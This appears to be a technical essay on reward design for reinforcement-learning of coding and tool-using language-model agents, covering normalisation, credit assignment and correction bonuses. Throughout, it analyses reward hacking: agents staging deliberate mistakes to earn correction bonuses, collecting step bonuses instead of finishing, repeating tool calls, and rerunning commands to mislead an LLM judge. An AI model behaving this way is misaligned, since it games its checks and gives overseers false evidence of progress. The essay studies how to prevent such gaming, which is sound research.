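The simplest change is to stop dividing by the spread. A penalty of 0.01 then produces differences of about 0.01 in every group, as the last column of the table shows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends the same change for a different reason, which is that division gives more weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the reward was a noisy score from another model, but made little difference when it was a sparse and reliable verdict. This fits the arithmetic, because a pass-or-fail reward has no small differences to magnify.

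Removing the division has drawbacks too. Updates then scale with the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the update unless the designer adjusts the learning rate. In a simplified simulation by Bay and Yearick, the version without division also stalled on the hardest problems, where division helped.

A compromise is to subtract each group's own average, then divide the results by one number shared across the training batch. Lin and colleagues use the root mean square of the advantages as that number. Suppose a batch contains only the two groups from the table with a penalty of 0.01, one where all attempts succeed and one where two succeed. The shared divisor is about 0.35. Advantages are about ±1.4 in the mixed group and never exceed 0.05 in size in the all-success group, so success still counts for much more than the number of attempts.

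Designers need to check which version their software uses. By default, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, samples eight answers per task and divides by the group's spread. It can also divide by the spread across the whole batch, or not divide. It logs the share of samples in groups with no spread. Adding an attempt penalty will lower this figure even if the agent succeeds and fails exactly as before, so the designer should also log how many groups contain only successes or only failures.

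The result also depends on whether the library adds the rewards together before normalising them, which is the default, or normalises each reward first. In the mixed group with scores 1.00, 0.99, 0 and 0, only the second episode received the 0.01 penalty. Normalised separately, the outcome rewards become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the penalties become +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. If the two have equal weight, the successful second episode ends up at −0.73, below the failures at −0.42, even though its penalty was only 0.01.

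Li and Shi also normalise the outcome and the penalty separately, so that the outcome doesn't outweigh a rare penalty. But they apply the penalty to the tokens of the offending action rather than to the whole episode. Whether a reward works can therefore depend on which tokens receive it.

### Which tokens receive the credit

Standard GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a rejected patch gets as much credit as the repair that follows it. If the agent fails four times while other episodes in the group succeed, training discourages everything it wrote in the failed episode, even if it correctly located the bug from a test report.

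*TACO* (2026) describes the same problem for models that write code as a step towards an answer. Training reinforces the code whenever the final answer is right, whether or not the code helped, and discourages sound early reasoning whenever a later tool call makes the answer wrong. These errors need not cancel out across a group. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that in one common method, the total credit for tool calls turns negative if failed episodes contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. This can happen even when most episodes succeed.

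Reinforcing a failed patch in one episode doesn't necessarily make such patches more common, because they also appear in episodes that never recover. In the earlier example, the cautious first patch passes 40% of the time and a retry fixes half of the failures, so the agent solves the task 70% of the time. If we don't divide by the spread, the average first patch that passes earns 1 − 0.70 = +0.30, and the average one that fails earns 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. Training still discourages failed first patches overall.

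The incentive to get the first patch right is weaker than it could be, though, because passing and failing first patches differ in reward by 0.5, whereas they would differ by 1 if the trainer scored the first attempt on its own. If retries fix a failed first attempt with probability *q*, the average difference under a success-only reward is 1 − *q*. As the agent gets better at repairs, *q* approaches one and training has less effect on whether the first attempt is right. If the agent gets a single retry and success on it earns half the reward, the difference is 1 − *q*/2, which never falls below one half. A correction bonus can make the difference negative, so that failing the first attempt earns more on average than passing it.

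Scoring each attempt by its own verdict keeps the difference at 1, and it worked better than one shared reward in Dao and colleagues' mathematics experiments. However, a failed attempt then gets no credit for what it reveals. In the earlier example, whole-episode credit favours the adventurous first patch, which leads to more solutions, while per-attempt credit favours the cautious one, which passes more often. The better choice depends on whether the deployed agent can retry.

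Crediting each attempt separately also requires comparing attempts fairly. First patches for the same bug start from the same code and the same report, but second patches follow different failures. One agent may need to change a single character, while another has to undo a rewrite of the wrong file. *RTPO* (2026) points out that once episodes have reached different states, comparing them no longer measures the quality of the current action alone. Sampling several retries after the same failure would make the comparison fair but would take more computation.

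A critic, a model trained to predict the final reward from any point in an episode, can replace those extra samples. Liu and colleagues train with one, using the Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm. With their settings, a token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. For the cautious patch with a success-only reward, an accurate critic would predict 0.7 at the start and 0.5 after a rejection. A successful repair would then get +0.5 and the failed patch before it +0.3. The failed patch therefore still gets positive credit in episodes that recover, though less than the repair.

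Other methods use extra information about each step. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one that credits early turns for their own results plus part of the final outcome, and later turns mainly for the outcome. *Lean4AgenticRL* compares steps with others from the same stage of work, such as testing. It uses stage rewards only if no episode in the group succeeded or at least 75% did. Otherwise, it uses only the outcome.

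*TRACE* (2026) measures how much each tool call by a search agent changes the likelihood that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. In some failed episodes, this identifies the call after which the agent lost an answer that its evidence had already supported. For the code-fixing agent, a similar method would need a known correct patch, and it might give too little credit to a good repair written differently.

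An episode's length can also change how much credit each token gets. The original GRPO divides an episode's contribution by its length in tokens. If the agent fails four times with patches of similar length, each token gets about a quarter of the penalty it would get after a single failure. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this leads models towards longer wrong answers. For an agent that retries, it would favour long runs of failed attempts over short ones. Hugging Face's library no longer divides by each answer's own length by default.

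## Rewarding corrections without rewarding deliberate mistakes

The correction bonus in the earlier payoff table made a repaired patch worth more than one that was right from the start. SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2024 to train a model to review its own answers, uses a very similar bonus. They did not report the model failing on purpose. The bonus could have encouraged deliberate mistakes, but SCoRe never credits the first attempt with the reward for the second.

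### How SCoRe trains two attempts

SCoRe uses the two-attempt set-up described earlier, in which the model reviews its first answer without knowing whether it was right. During training, a checker gives each right answer one point and each wrong answer none.

Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only the second answer, which should have widened the gap in accuracy between the two attempts. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap stayed the same because the model soon stopped changing its answer. They call this "behaviour collapse". They argue that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems either by correcting mistakes on the second attempt or by giving its best possible answer first and then repeating it. Only the habit of correcting carries over to new problems, and the reward doesn't favour it.

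SCoRe counters the collapse in two stages. In the first, the trainer again rewards only the second answer, but a strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. Since the model can't earn more by improving its first answers, it has to learn to correct them. In the second stage, the trainer rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = *a* × (second score − first score)

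The bonus is positive when the model turns a wrong answer into a right one, negative by the same amount when it does the reverse, and zero otherwise. The value of *a* was 10 for both mathematics and programming.

The next table compares the full method's results on competition mathematics with those of versions in which the researchers removed or replaced a part.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
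|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Second stage imitates successful repairs instead | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on first attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The test set had 500 problems, so the bonus accounts for nine more correct final answers and the first stage for fifteen. These differences are modest, and the table has no error margins. First-attempt accuracy, the most important comparison for detecting deliberate mistakes, was the same with and without the bonus.

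For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, on short Python tasks and tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of problems, without showing it any test results. Before training, it solved 53.7% of the problems on the first attempt and 56.7% on the second; afterwards, it solved 52.4% and 64.6%. The wrong-to-right rate rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the right-to-wrong rate fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Unlike in mathematics, most of the gain came from additional repairs. Deliberate mistakes would also produce fewer correct first attempts and more repairs, but the model solved only two fewer of the 164 problems on its first attempt.

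Revisions also raised accuracy more than extra independent answers did. When the trained model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem and took a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points with 32 independent answers and by 10.5 points with 16 answers and one revision of each.

This skill may not help a model respond to other people's objections. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B with their own implementation of SCoRe and then gave it arguments against its answers. The trained model abandoned a correct answer on 12.2% of all questions, up from 10.3% before training.

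### When a staged failure pays

Whether the bonus encourages staging depends on how much of the second attempt's reward also goes to the first. Call this fraction *g*; in reinforcement learning it is known as the discount factor. If the model is wrong and then right, the second attempt earns 1 + *a*, so the first attempt gets credit of *g*(1 + *a*). If the model is right both times, there is no bonus and the first attempt gets 1 + *g*. A staged failure therefore pays when

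*g*(1 + *a*) > 1 + *g*, which simplifies to *ga* > 1.

With *g* = 1 and *a* = 2, staging a correction earns 3 and being right twice earns 2. SCoRe uses *g* = 0, so a wrong first attempt gets 0 and a right one gets 1, however large the bonus is. With *a* = 10, staging would earn more than being right twice for any *g* above 0.1.

| Two attempts | Reward for the second attempt (*a* = 10) | Credit to the first if *g* = 0 | Credit to the first if *g* = 1 |
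|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the result of copying SCoRe's bonus into a standard group-normalised trainer. Such a trainer scores the whole episode at once, so *g* is effectively 1. If both attempts are right in two episodes of a group of four, and the other two episodes contain a repaired mistake, the scores are 2, 2, 11 and 11. The two episodes without a mistake fall below the average of 6.5, so training discourages everything in them.

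With *g* = 0, the bonus has the same effect, on average, as multiplying the second attempt's score by eleven. This is because the first score is already fixed when the model writes its second answer. After a wrong first answer, the second earns 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After a right first answer, it earns 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. In both cases, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues compared the bonus only with no bonus, so their results don't show whether a plain multiplier would work equally well.

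They also tried letting later reward reach the first attempt, with *g* = 0.8 and *a* = 1. The model again ended up not correcting its answers. Since *ga* was 0.8, staging would have earned 1.6 and being right twice would have earned 1.8, so this run doesn't show what happens when staging earns more.

So far the calculation assumes that the second attempt always succeeds. Suppose instead that the model repairs a wrong first answer with probability *q* and keeps a right one with probability *h*. The average credit to the first attempt is then:

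- *gq*(1 + *a*) if the first answer is wrong
- 1 + *g*(*h* − (1 − *h*)*a*) if it is right

If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one and *g* = 1, a wrong first answer earns more reward on average than a right one when *q* is above 2/(1 + *a*). This threshold is 67% for *a* = 2 and 18% for *a* = 10.

A model that often changes right answers to wrong ones has an even stronger incentive to be wrong first. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept about 70% of its right answers and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. With *g* = 1 and *a* = 10, a wrong first answer would have earned about 1.1 on average and a right one about −1.3, because of the large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Training without stages would have pushed the model towards wrong first answers. At the rates it reached after SCoRe, 98% and 14.5%, a right first answer would have earned slightly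 more than a wrong one, 1.7 compared with 1.6.

However, repair rates on honest mistakes understate the reward for staging mistakes. An agent that already has a working patch can break one line and restore it almost every time, so its *q* is close to one. An agent can also learn this behaviour gradually. Of the mistakes it makes by chance, the ones that are easy to undo lead to the bonus most often, so training reinforces them most.

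### Charging for lost progress

A similar problem arose in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop, because it earned reward whenever it approached the goal and lost none when it moved away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that well-known faults of this kind come from extra rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, now called potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each situation *s* a number, its potential Φ(*s*), which is usually higher the closer the agent is to success. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra

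*g*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

With *g* = 1, a rise in potential adds as much reward as an equal fall subtracts. Suppose the potential is the share of tests that the code-fixing agent's program passes, and this share goes from 50% to 80%, down to 20% and then up to 100%. If only increases counted, the agent would get a reward of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, but only 0.5 for going straight from 50% to 100%. If decreases are subtracted, the agent gets 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.5, the same as for the direct route.

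When *g* is below 1, multiplying Φ(*s*′) by *g* closes a smaller loophole. Suppose *g* = 0.9 and the agent gains one unit of potential, then loses it on the next step. Without the factor, it would receive 1 for the gain and lose 0.9 after discounting, a net reward of 0.1 each time it repeated the cycle. With the factor, it receives only 0.9 for the gain, which the discounted loss cancels.

SCoRe's bonus also subtracts as much for spoiling a right answer as it adds for correcting a wrong one, but it starts measuring too late, after the first attempt. In a full potential-based version, the potential would be zero before the first attempt, *a* after a right answer and zero after a wrong one. A model that was right both times would get a bonus of *a* on the first attempt, and one that corrected a mistake would get the same bonus on the second. With *g* = 1 and *a* = 2, being right twice would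 earn 4 in total and staging a mistake would earn 3. That one-point gap would stay the same however large *a* was. SCoRe leaves out the bonus for a right first answer, so a model that starts with a mistake loses no bonus by doing so and can still earn one by correcting it.

The theorem also requires the potential after the end of the episode to be the same for every outcome, usually zero. The two-attempt example doesn't meet this condition, because its potential at that point depends on the final answer. The bonus therefore raises the reward for finishing with a right answer, but gives no advantage to reaching it through a mistake.

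Conversely, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that any other addition to the reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change which behaviour is best unless the designer knows more about the task. SCoRe's protection against staging therefore comes from setting *g* to zero, not from the form of its bonus.

Potential-based shaping is of limited help in getting more corrections. It doesn't change which strategies are best, so it can't break the tie between correcting answers and repeating them. Kumar and colleagues blame that tie for the collapse. Shaping also does very little under standard group normalisation, because the shaping rewards cancel out within each episode before the trainer compares episodes, leaving at most a larger reward for final success. Shaping is more useful when the trainer credits attempts separately, since it can then reward progress as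 soon as it occurs.

Equal penalties don't guarantee balanced behaviour either. Abbasloo and Cheng subtracted 0.5 from the reward when a model gave up a right answer after a challenge, and also when it ended up wrong after rejecting a right challenge. Training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge from 53.3% to 88.9%, and overall accuracy after a challenge improved. But the model became worse at accepting valid corrections. When only the challenger was right, it ended up right 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%.

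### Keeping the reward away from the mistake

Designers can also reward a correction without rewarding the failed attempt before it. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task writes an explanation of what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, training reinforces only the tokens of the explanation, and neither attempt gets credit. Bensal and colleagues also collected the failures in advance, by sampling up to 64 answers per task from the original model, and built the training set from them, so the model can't gain reward by producing new ones.

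Bensal and colleagues tested the method on function calling, where a model must choose a tool and fill in its parameters. First-attempt accuracy for Qwen2 7B rose from 66.4% to 72.2%, even though training never rewarded a first attempt. They suggest that practicing reflection improves reasoning more generally. The share of failures that Qwen2 7B repaired on its second try rose from 9% to 18%, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 17% to 20%.

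The model can still earn this reward by solving the problem inside its explanation and then copying the solution into the retry. The reward depends only on whether the retry succeeds, so an explanation that contains the solution earns the same reward as a useful diagnosis.

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) combines a similar correction stage with ordinary training on first attempts. Ordinary training samples twelve answers per problem and stores the wrong ones from problems that the model solves between a third and two thirds of the time. Every fifth iteration, the model sees some of these problems with a stored wrong answer, writes an analysis and then gives a corrected solution. If the solution is right, training reinforces only the analysis, so the reward for the correction never reaches the episode in which the model made the mistake.

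They compared the methods on two DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 74.6% |
| GRPO on single attempts | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| *Reflect, Retry, Reward* | 61.6% | 75.6% |
| ScRPO | 64.8% | 77.8% |

Rewarding only explanations did slightly worse than ordinary training, which suggests that designers should keep rewarding first attempts directly. ScRPO did best, but its correction stage accounts for only part of its lead. When Li and colleagues removed the filter that selects problems of middling difficulty, the 7B model scored 76.6%, only 0.2 points above GRPO. Crediting the corrected solution as well as the analysis lowered its score to 76.1%.

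These benchmarks test single answers, so they don't show whether the models became better at correcting themselves in use. Repairs of the stored mistakes are more direct evidence. A successful repair earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, and the 7B model's average reward rose from 0.15 to a peak of 0.32 during training.

Storing mistakes separately is harder when a model checks and revises its work within one response. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution until they judge it correct. The models first learn this format from examples that contain up to three wrong solutions before the right one. Imitating the full examples would teach the models to write wrong solutions, so this stage trains them only on the verifications and the final solution.

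One version of their reinforcement learning then scores each step separately. A solution scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A verification scores +1 if it correctly judges whether the solution is right and −1 if it doesn't. If the trainer added up these scores, a right solution with a correct verification would total 2. Making and flagging a mistake first would add −1 + 1 = 0, so the model would not be penalized for the mistake. If wrong solutions scored 0 instead of −1, each flagged mistake would add a point, so the model could raise its total by making several.

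Ma and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only for its own score, measured against the average for steps that follow the same sequence of earlier scores. A retry after one flagged failure is therefore compared with other retries after one flagged failure, so the earlier mistake neither raises nor lowers its credit.

S2R raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. However, the same model reached 80.2% after imitating a similar number of long worked solutions from a stronger model, so most of the gain did not require rewarding corrections. Scoring each step mainly helped weaker models, while stronger ones gained more consistently when only the last solution was rewarded.

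*S2R* still lets the model produce its own mistakes during reinforcement learning, while *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from stored mistakes. Given a partial solution that ends in a wrong step, the model learns to prefer a continuation that flags and corrects the step over one that carries on from it. The wrong step is part of the input, so training never makes it more likely. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy for Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 50.2% to 53.0%, compared with 51.9% after similar training without the correction stage. For the newer Qwen3-8B, it rose only from 63.9% to 64.5%. Some of these differences may come from the extra training in the correction stage.

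Stored mistakes may differ from the ones the agent makes later. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of wrong and right answers from its original version. It got better at correcting stored first answers, but worse at correcting its own new ones as training went on. In their programming experiment, a model trained this way repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost the same as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it revised its own work on HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2. ScRPO reduces the mismatch by collecting mistakes throughout training.

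*R$^3$L*, the method that reflects on a failed run and restarts from the point of failure, adds supervised training on repairs that a checker has verified. According to the paper, this training preserves the ability to retry, which faded in similar methods without it. One measure of progress in the paper is how often a retry earns more than the original attempt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this happened 73.9% of the time on household tasks and 36.5% of the time in a simulated shop. Worse original attempts would also raise this figure, so designers who use it need to monitor first attempts too.

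The designer of the code-fixing agent could save the code, the rejected patch and the test report from recent failures, then start separate repair episodes from them. A successful repair would earn full reward in those episodes. Ordinary episodes, which start from the bug report, would give no bonus for recovering from a mistake.

### Paying less for a recovery than for a clean success

If the trainer has to score whole episodes, the designer can prevent staging by adjusting the size of the rewards. Suppose a right first answer earns an extra *w*, and correcting a wrong answer earns an extra *b*. If the agent can always correct its answer, staging a mistake earns more than answering correctly the first time when *b* is greater than *w*. In the earlier payoff table, *w* was 0 and *b* was 0.5. In SCoRe's reward with *g* = 1, *w* would be 1 and *b* would be 10.

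Under Abbasloo and Cheng's published reward, making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it earns the same as being right throughout. A model gets 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for judging the challenge correctly, for a total of 2.4. A model that recovers from a wrong first answer and a wrong challenge gets doubled credit of 2, plus 0.4 if it judges the challenge correctly, which is also 2.4. If the reward for the first answer were any lower, a model that could reliably correct its deliberate mistakes would earn more by making them.

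Such recoveries were rare in the tests, so the doubled reward is hard to earn honestly. When the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, the trained Qwen3-8B found the right answer only 4.3% of the time. An agent that already knew the answer but deliberately gave a wrong one first could earn the reward much more often.

The code-fixing agent's episodes end as soon as it submits a correct patch, so every success is either immediate or a recovery from an earlier failure. If a recovery earns 1.5, an immediate success has to earn more, say 1.6, so that the agent has no reason to fail on purpose. This is the same as giving 1.6 for any success and subtracting 0.1 if there was a failure first, so in this setting a correction bonus that doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes is equivalent to a small penalty for late success.

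### Evidence of staged failures in language models

There is little direct evidence of staging in language models. Abbasloo and Cheng report it but give no details. They also acknowledge that the improvement in first answers in their published runs is only a limited check for staging, because first answers improved even in runs that did not reward the second answer. A bonus could slow that improvement without reversing it, and comparing the trained model with the untrained one would miss the effect.

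In their implementation of SCoRe, Gemma-2 9B, an older Google model, improved its average first-answer accuracy from 27.0% to 32.9% over nine benchmarks. On SAT mathematics questions, however, its first-answer accuracy averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points across three runs, compared with 85.2% when it was trained on first answers alone. The lower score could be a sign of staging, but it could also arise because SCoRe keeps first answers close to the original model's for the first half of training in this implementation.

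The description of the credit rule doesn't establish whether the agent had an incentive to stage mistakes. Abbasloo and Cheng used *a* = 10 and write that rewards were "per turn, with no discounting across turns". If the first answer also received the full reward for the second, staging a mistake would have earned 11, compared with 2 for being right twice. If each answer received only its own reward, there was no incentive to stage one.

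The SCoRe experiments of Kumar and colleagues don't settle the question either, because staging failures wouldn't have increased the reward in any run whose settings they report. In the collapse they observed, the model tended to leave its answers unchanged. The case for expecting staged failures therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic and on older agents, such as the one that rode its bicycle in loops. A direct test would train one model with *g* = 1 and *a* = 10 and another with the same settings but no bonus, then compare their first-attempt accuracy.

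## Rewarding intermediate steps without rewarding repeated tool calls

Designers also reward steps that come before any answer, such as running the tests or retrying after an error message, mainly because success can be too rare to learn from. If the code-fixing agent solves 2% of its bugs, all eight episodes fail in 85% of groups, so an outcome reward gives no training signal in those groups.

Li and Shi measured this waste on a chain of file operations that a 4-billion-parameter model completed about 8% of the time before training. With an outcome reward, 65% of training iterations contained only failures, so the model learned nothing from them. Replacing all-failure groups with newly sampled ones lowered the share to 54%, but the trainer had to generate 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. Rewarding calls that met a requirement (for example, testing a change before submitting it) and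 penalising calls that broke one lowered the share to 8% without extra episodes.

Each of these rewards depends on something the trainer can count, and an agent can often raise the count without getting closer to a solution. If the designer rewards test runs, the agent can run the tests on unchanged code. If the designer rewards edits, it can rename a variable, and if the designer rewards writing tests, it can write one that checks whether 1 + 1 = 2. When retrying after a tool error earns a reward, the agent can stage a small failure by calling the test runner with a wrong path and then with the right one. The number of passing tests is closer to the real goal, but an agent can break and repair the same function repeatedly unless it loses as much reward for the damage as it gains for the repair, as in potential-based shaping.

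### A code-repair controller that stopped finishing

Two Stanford students tested rewards of this kind for a 2026 course report. They trained a controller, a network of about 7,000 parameters, to choose one of eight actions at each step. It could call a fixed language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write a revision, a critique, a new test or either of two kinds of edit. It could also inspect the program, run the tests or stop. Its input was thirty numbers describing the episode, such as the number of failing tests and the last three actions, and did not include the code. An episode ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps.

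The students trained five controllers with each of three rewards. The first gave 1 if the controller stopped while all its available tests passed, and 0 otherwise. The second also charged for tokens and test runs. The third added eight terms to the first, four of them bonuses:

- 0.02 for the first test run after each edit
- 0.05 for each test by which the number of failures fell
- 0.05 for writing a new valid test
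- 0.10 for writing a test that caught an existing bug

The other four were penalties. The controller lost 0.05 for a syntax error or for stopping without testing, and 0.02 for repeating an action or writing redundant tests.

The table compares the trained controllers. Success is the average of the middle runs on 29 held-out programming problems.

| Reward | Test runs, share of actions | Stopping, share of actions | Steps per episode | Success |
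|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | about 9% | 15% | 6.4 | 73.6% |
| Success with usage charges | 8% | 19% | 5.2 | 78.2% |
| Success with eight extra terms | 31% | 4% | 14.5 | 0% |

All five controllers trained with the extra terms were solving none of the problems by the end of training. Four of them had solved 80% to 90% of a ten-problem sample early on, but lost that ability before training was half over. A single call to the language model without a controller solved 79.3% of the problems, and choosing actions at random solved 48.3%.

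According to the students, the controller learned to collect bonuses for running and writing tests, and avoided stopping because that would end the episode. We can check this by adding up the bonuses available in 20 steps. The next table assumes that the repetition penalty applies when the same action occurs twice in a row, and that a test that catches a bug earns both bonuses for new tests. It omits the penalty for redundant tests.

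| Repeated behaviour | Bonuses in 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Edit, then run the tests | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 |
| Write a valid test, then inspect the program | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Write a test that catches the bug, then inspect the program | 10 × 0.15 = 1.50 |
| Write a test that catches the bug at every step | 20 × 0.15 − 19 × 0.02 = 2.62 |

The values in the last two rows exceed the reward of 1 for finishing. They would still exceed it, at 1.32 and 2.24, if every test after the first also lost 0.02 for being redundant. The agent can earn the largest bonus only while the program has a bug to catch, so repairing the program removes its best source of extra reward.

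Running tests increased most visibly, but it earns very little. The controller spent 31% of its 14.5 steps per episode running tests, which is about 4.5 runs and could earn at most 0.09. If bonuses outweighed the reward for finishing, most of the bonus reward must have come from new tests or from reductions in failures. The students did not remove the reward terms one at a time, so we can't tell from their experiment which ones mattered.

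The arithmetic also shows why their attempted fix failed. Originally, every test run after an edit earned 0.02, so the controller could make one edit, then alternate between running the tests and inspecting the program, for a total of 0.20. To stop it from repeating test runs for reward, they limited the bonus to the first run after each edit. But the controller could still earn 0.20 by alternating between edits and test runs, because each edit made the bonus available again even if it improved nothing.

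However, bonuses alone don't explain a success rate of exactly zero. A controller that collected bonuses for 19 steps and then stopped with a working program would also receive the reward of 1, so stopping late yields more reward than never stopping. The controller may have learned only that continuing yields more reward than stopping at once, which is true at almost every step. A small network trained on about 4,000 steps could learn that rule without learning the exception at the end.

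The students' testing method may also have made the collapse look more complete. The action shares come from training episodes, in which the controller drew its actions at random according to their probabilities. Stopping made up 4% of actions in episodes averaging 14.5 steps, or about 0.6 stops per episode, so more than half of those episodes ended because the controller stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the students' statement that most episodes reached the limit. In the held-out tests, however, the controller appears to have acted deterministically. If it always took the most likely action, a 4% chance of stopping could become zero. Testing the same controllers with randomly drawn actions would show how much of the collapse remains.

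The report is coursework that has not been peer reviewed. Its experiment covers only one set of bonuses and one tiny controller, and the students used the held-out problems to monitor training. It does not establish that step rewards generally ruin an agent. The report is useful mainly because it shows every term of the reward, so a designer can find the faults with a few multiplications.

### An email agent with credit for extra turns

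Corbitt (2025) gives a similar but less detailed example in the conference talk *How to Train Your Agent*. ART-E, a larger agent, answers questions by searching an email inbox and reading messages. Corbitt's company, OpenPipe, trained it from Qwen2.5 14B. A language model judged each answer against a reference answer, and correctness made up most of the reward. The trained agent answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the models OpenPipe tried in 2025 without further training.

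OpenPipe added about eight smaller rewards, of which Corbitt explains two. The first was a small bonus for using fewer turns (exchanges with the inbox). The agent's average rose above six turns early in training and later fell below that of every untrained model in the comparison. The second scored a wrong answer much lower than an admission that the agent could not find the answer. The trained agent made up fewer answers than the untrained models.

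According to ZenML, which summarises the project in a database of case studies, OpenPipe had done the opposite in an earlier experiment, giving partial credit for taking more turns in order to encourage exploration. The model learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the turn limit. This account is second-hand, and Corbitt does not mention the experiment in his talk, where the examples of exploited rewards come from other projects.

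A repeated search earned the same credit as a new one, and the model only had to copy text already in its context to repeat a call. If the agent found the answer in every episode of a group, their scores would differ mainly because of the number of turns, so group normalisation would reinforce the longest episodes.

ZenML also reports that rewards for intermediate results did not speed up ART-E's training, probably because the model already gave correct answers often enough to learn from them. Before adding step rewards, a designer can sample groups of attempts at the same task from the untrained agent and count how many groups contain both successes and failures. If most do, the outcome reward already gives a usable signal, and step rewards add opportunities for exploitation for little benefit.

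### How Lean4AgenticRL penalises repetition

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues keep the step rewards but try to stop the agent from earning them with actions that accomplish nothing. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. Another language model turns the plan into stages with conditions, such as reproducing the bug before fixing it or running a relevant test afterwards. Programs check the precisely defined conditions, and a language model judges the rest from the record of the agent's actions.

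These judgements are where repetition can pay, because the agent can mislead the judge by rerunning a test command. Wang and colleagues therefore check each tool call separately for six patterns:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running commands that do nothing or only wait
- printing fixed text
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step without any action before the end of the episode
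- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

Matching any of the six lowers a step's score, and avoiding them all adds nothing, so the agent can't gain reward from these checks. The caps on stage rewards described earlier also limit what the agent can gain from repetition, as does restricting those rewards to groups with no successes or a success rate of at least 75%.

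They also measured the exploit by training Qwen3.5 9B for 30 steps with and without the repetition penalties. The untrained model resolved 44.0% of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. Training with the full method raised this to 56.0%, while training without the penalties raised it to 49.4%. Without the penalties, repeated commands rose by 66.8% over the untrained model, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than under the full method. It also learned to print fixed text and to rerun commands that only read files. Such behaviour almost disappeared under the full method.

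This is good evidence that the stage rewards encouraged empty activity and that the penalties suppressed it. The comparison appears to rest on one training run each, so the 6.6-point difference in success is less certain than the change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the repetition misled the judge. In a separate check of 5,912 stage verdicts, a stronger model disagreed with 4.8%, but that figure includes both stages wrongly passed and stages wrongly failed.

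The penalty formula also works poorly in groups where every episode fails. It lowers a flagged step's score to −1, unless the score was already lower. This is a large loss in a solved episode, where the other steps score 0.5 or 1.5. In a failed episode, steps score −0.8 if their stage passed and −1.2 if it did not, so a flagged step in a stage that passed still scores higher than every step in a stage that failed.

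Suppose eight failed episodes each spend ten steps on testing. Seven fail the stage, and one passes it by misleading the judge with two flagged reruns. The average score over the eighty steps is −1.155, so even the flagged reruns score above average and training reinforces them. Scoring flagged steps at −1.5 would prevent this. In groups where between 0% and 75% of episodes succeed, the formula leaves out the penalties, so repetition doesn't lower the score. Neither problem seems to have done much harm in the reported training, but anyone who copies the formula should know about them.

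### The case for verifiable penalties

Li and Shi give a more general argument for penalties. They point out that in most environments, a program can recognise a bad move far more reliably than it can recognise progress. It can detect that an agent deleted a database or repeated a request that someone had just refused. It is much harder to decide whether reading a certain file brought the agent closer to fixing a bug, and an agent that could always decide this would have solved much of the task. They conclude that designers should use their automatic checks mainly for penalties.

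They tested this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model and five training runs for each reward. Adding a penalty for destructive commands reduced harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent was not causing less harm simply by doing less. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Success was too low to tell whether the penalty would hold back a capable agent.

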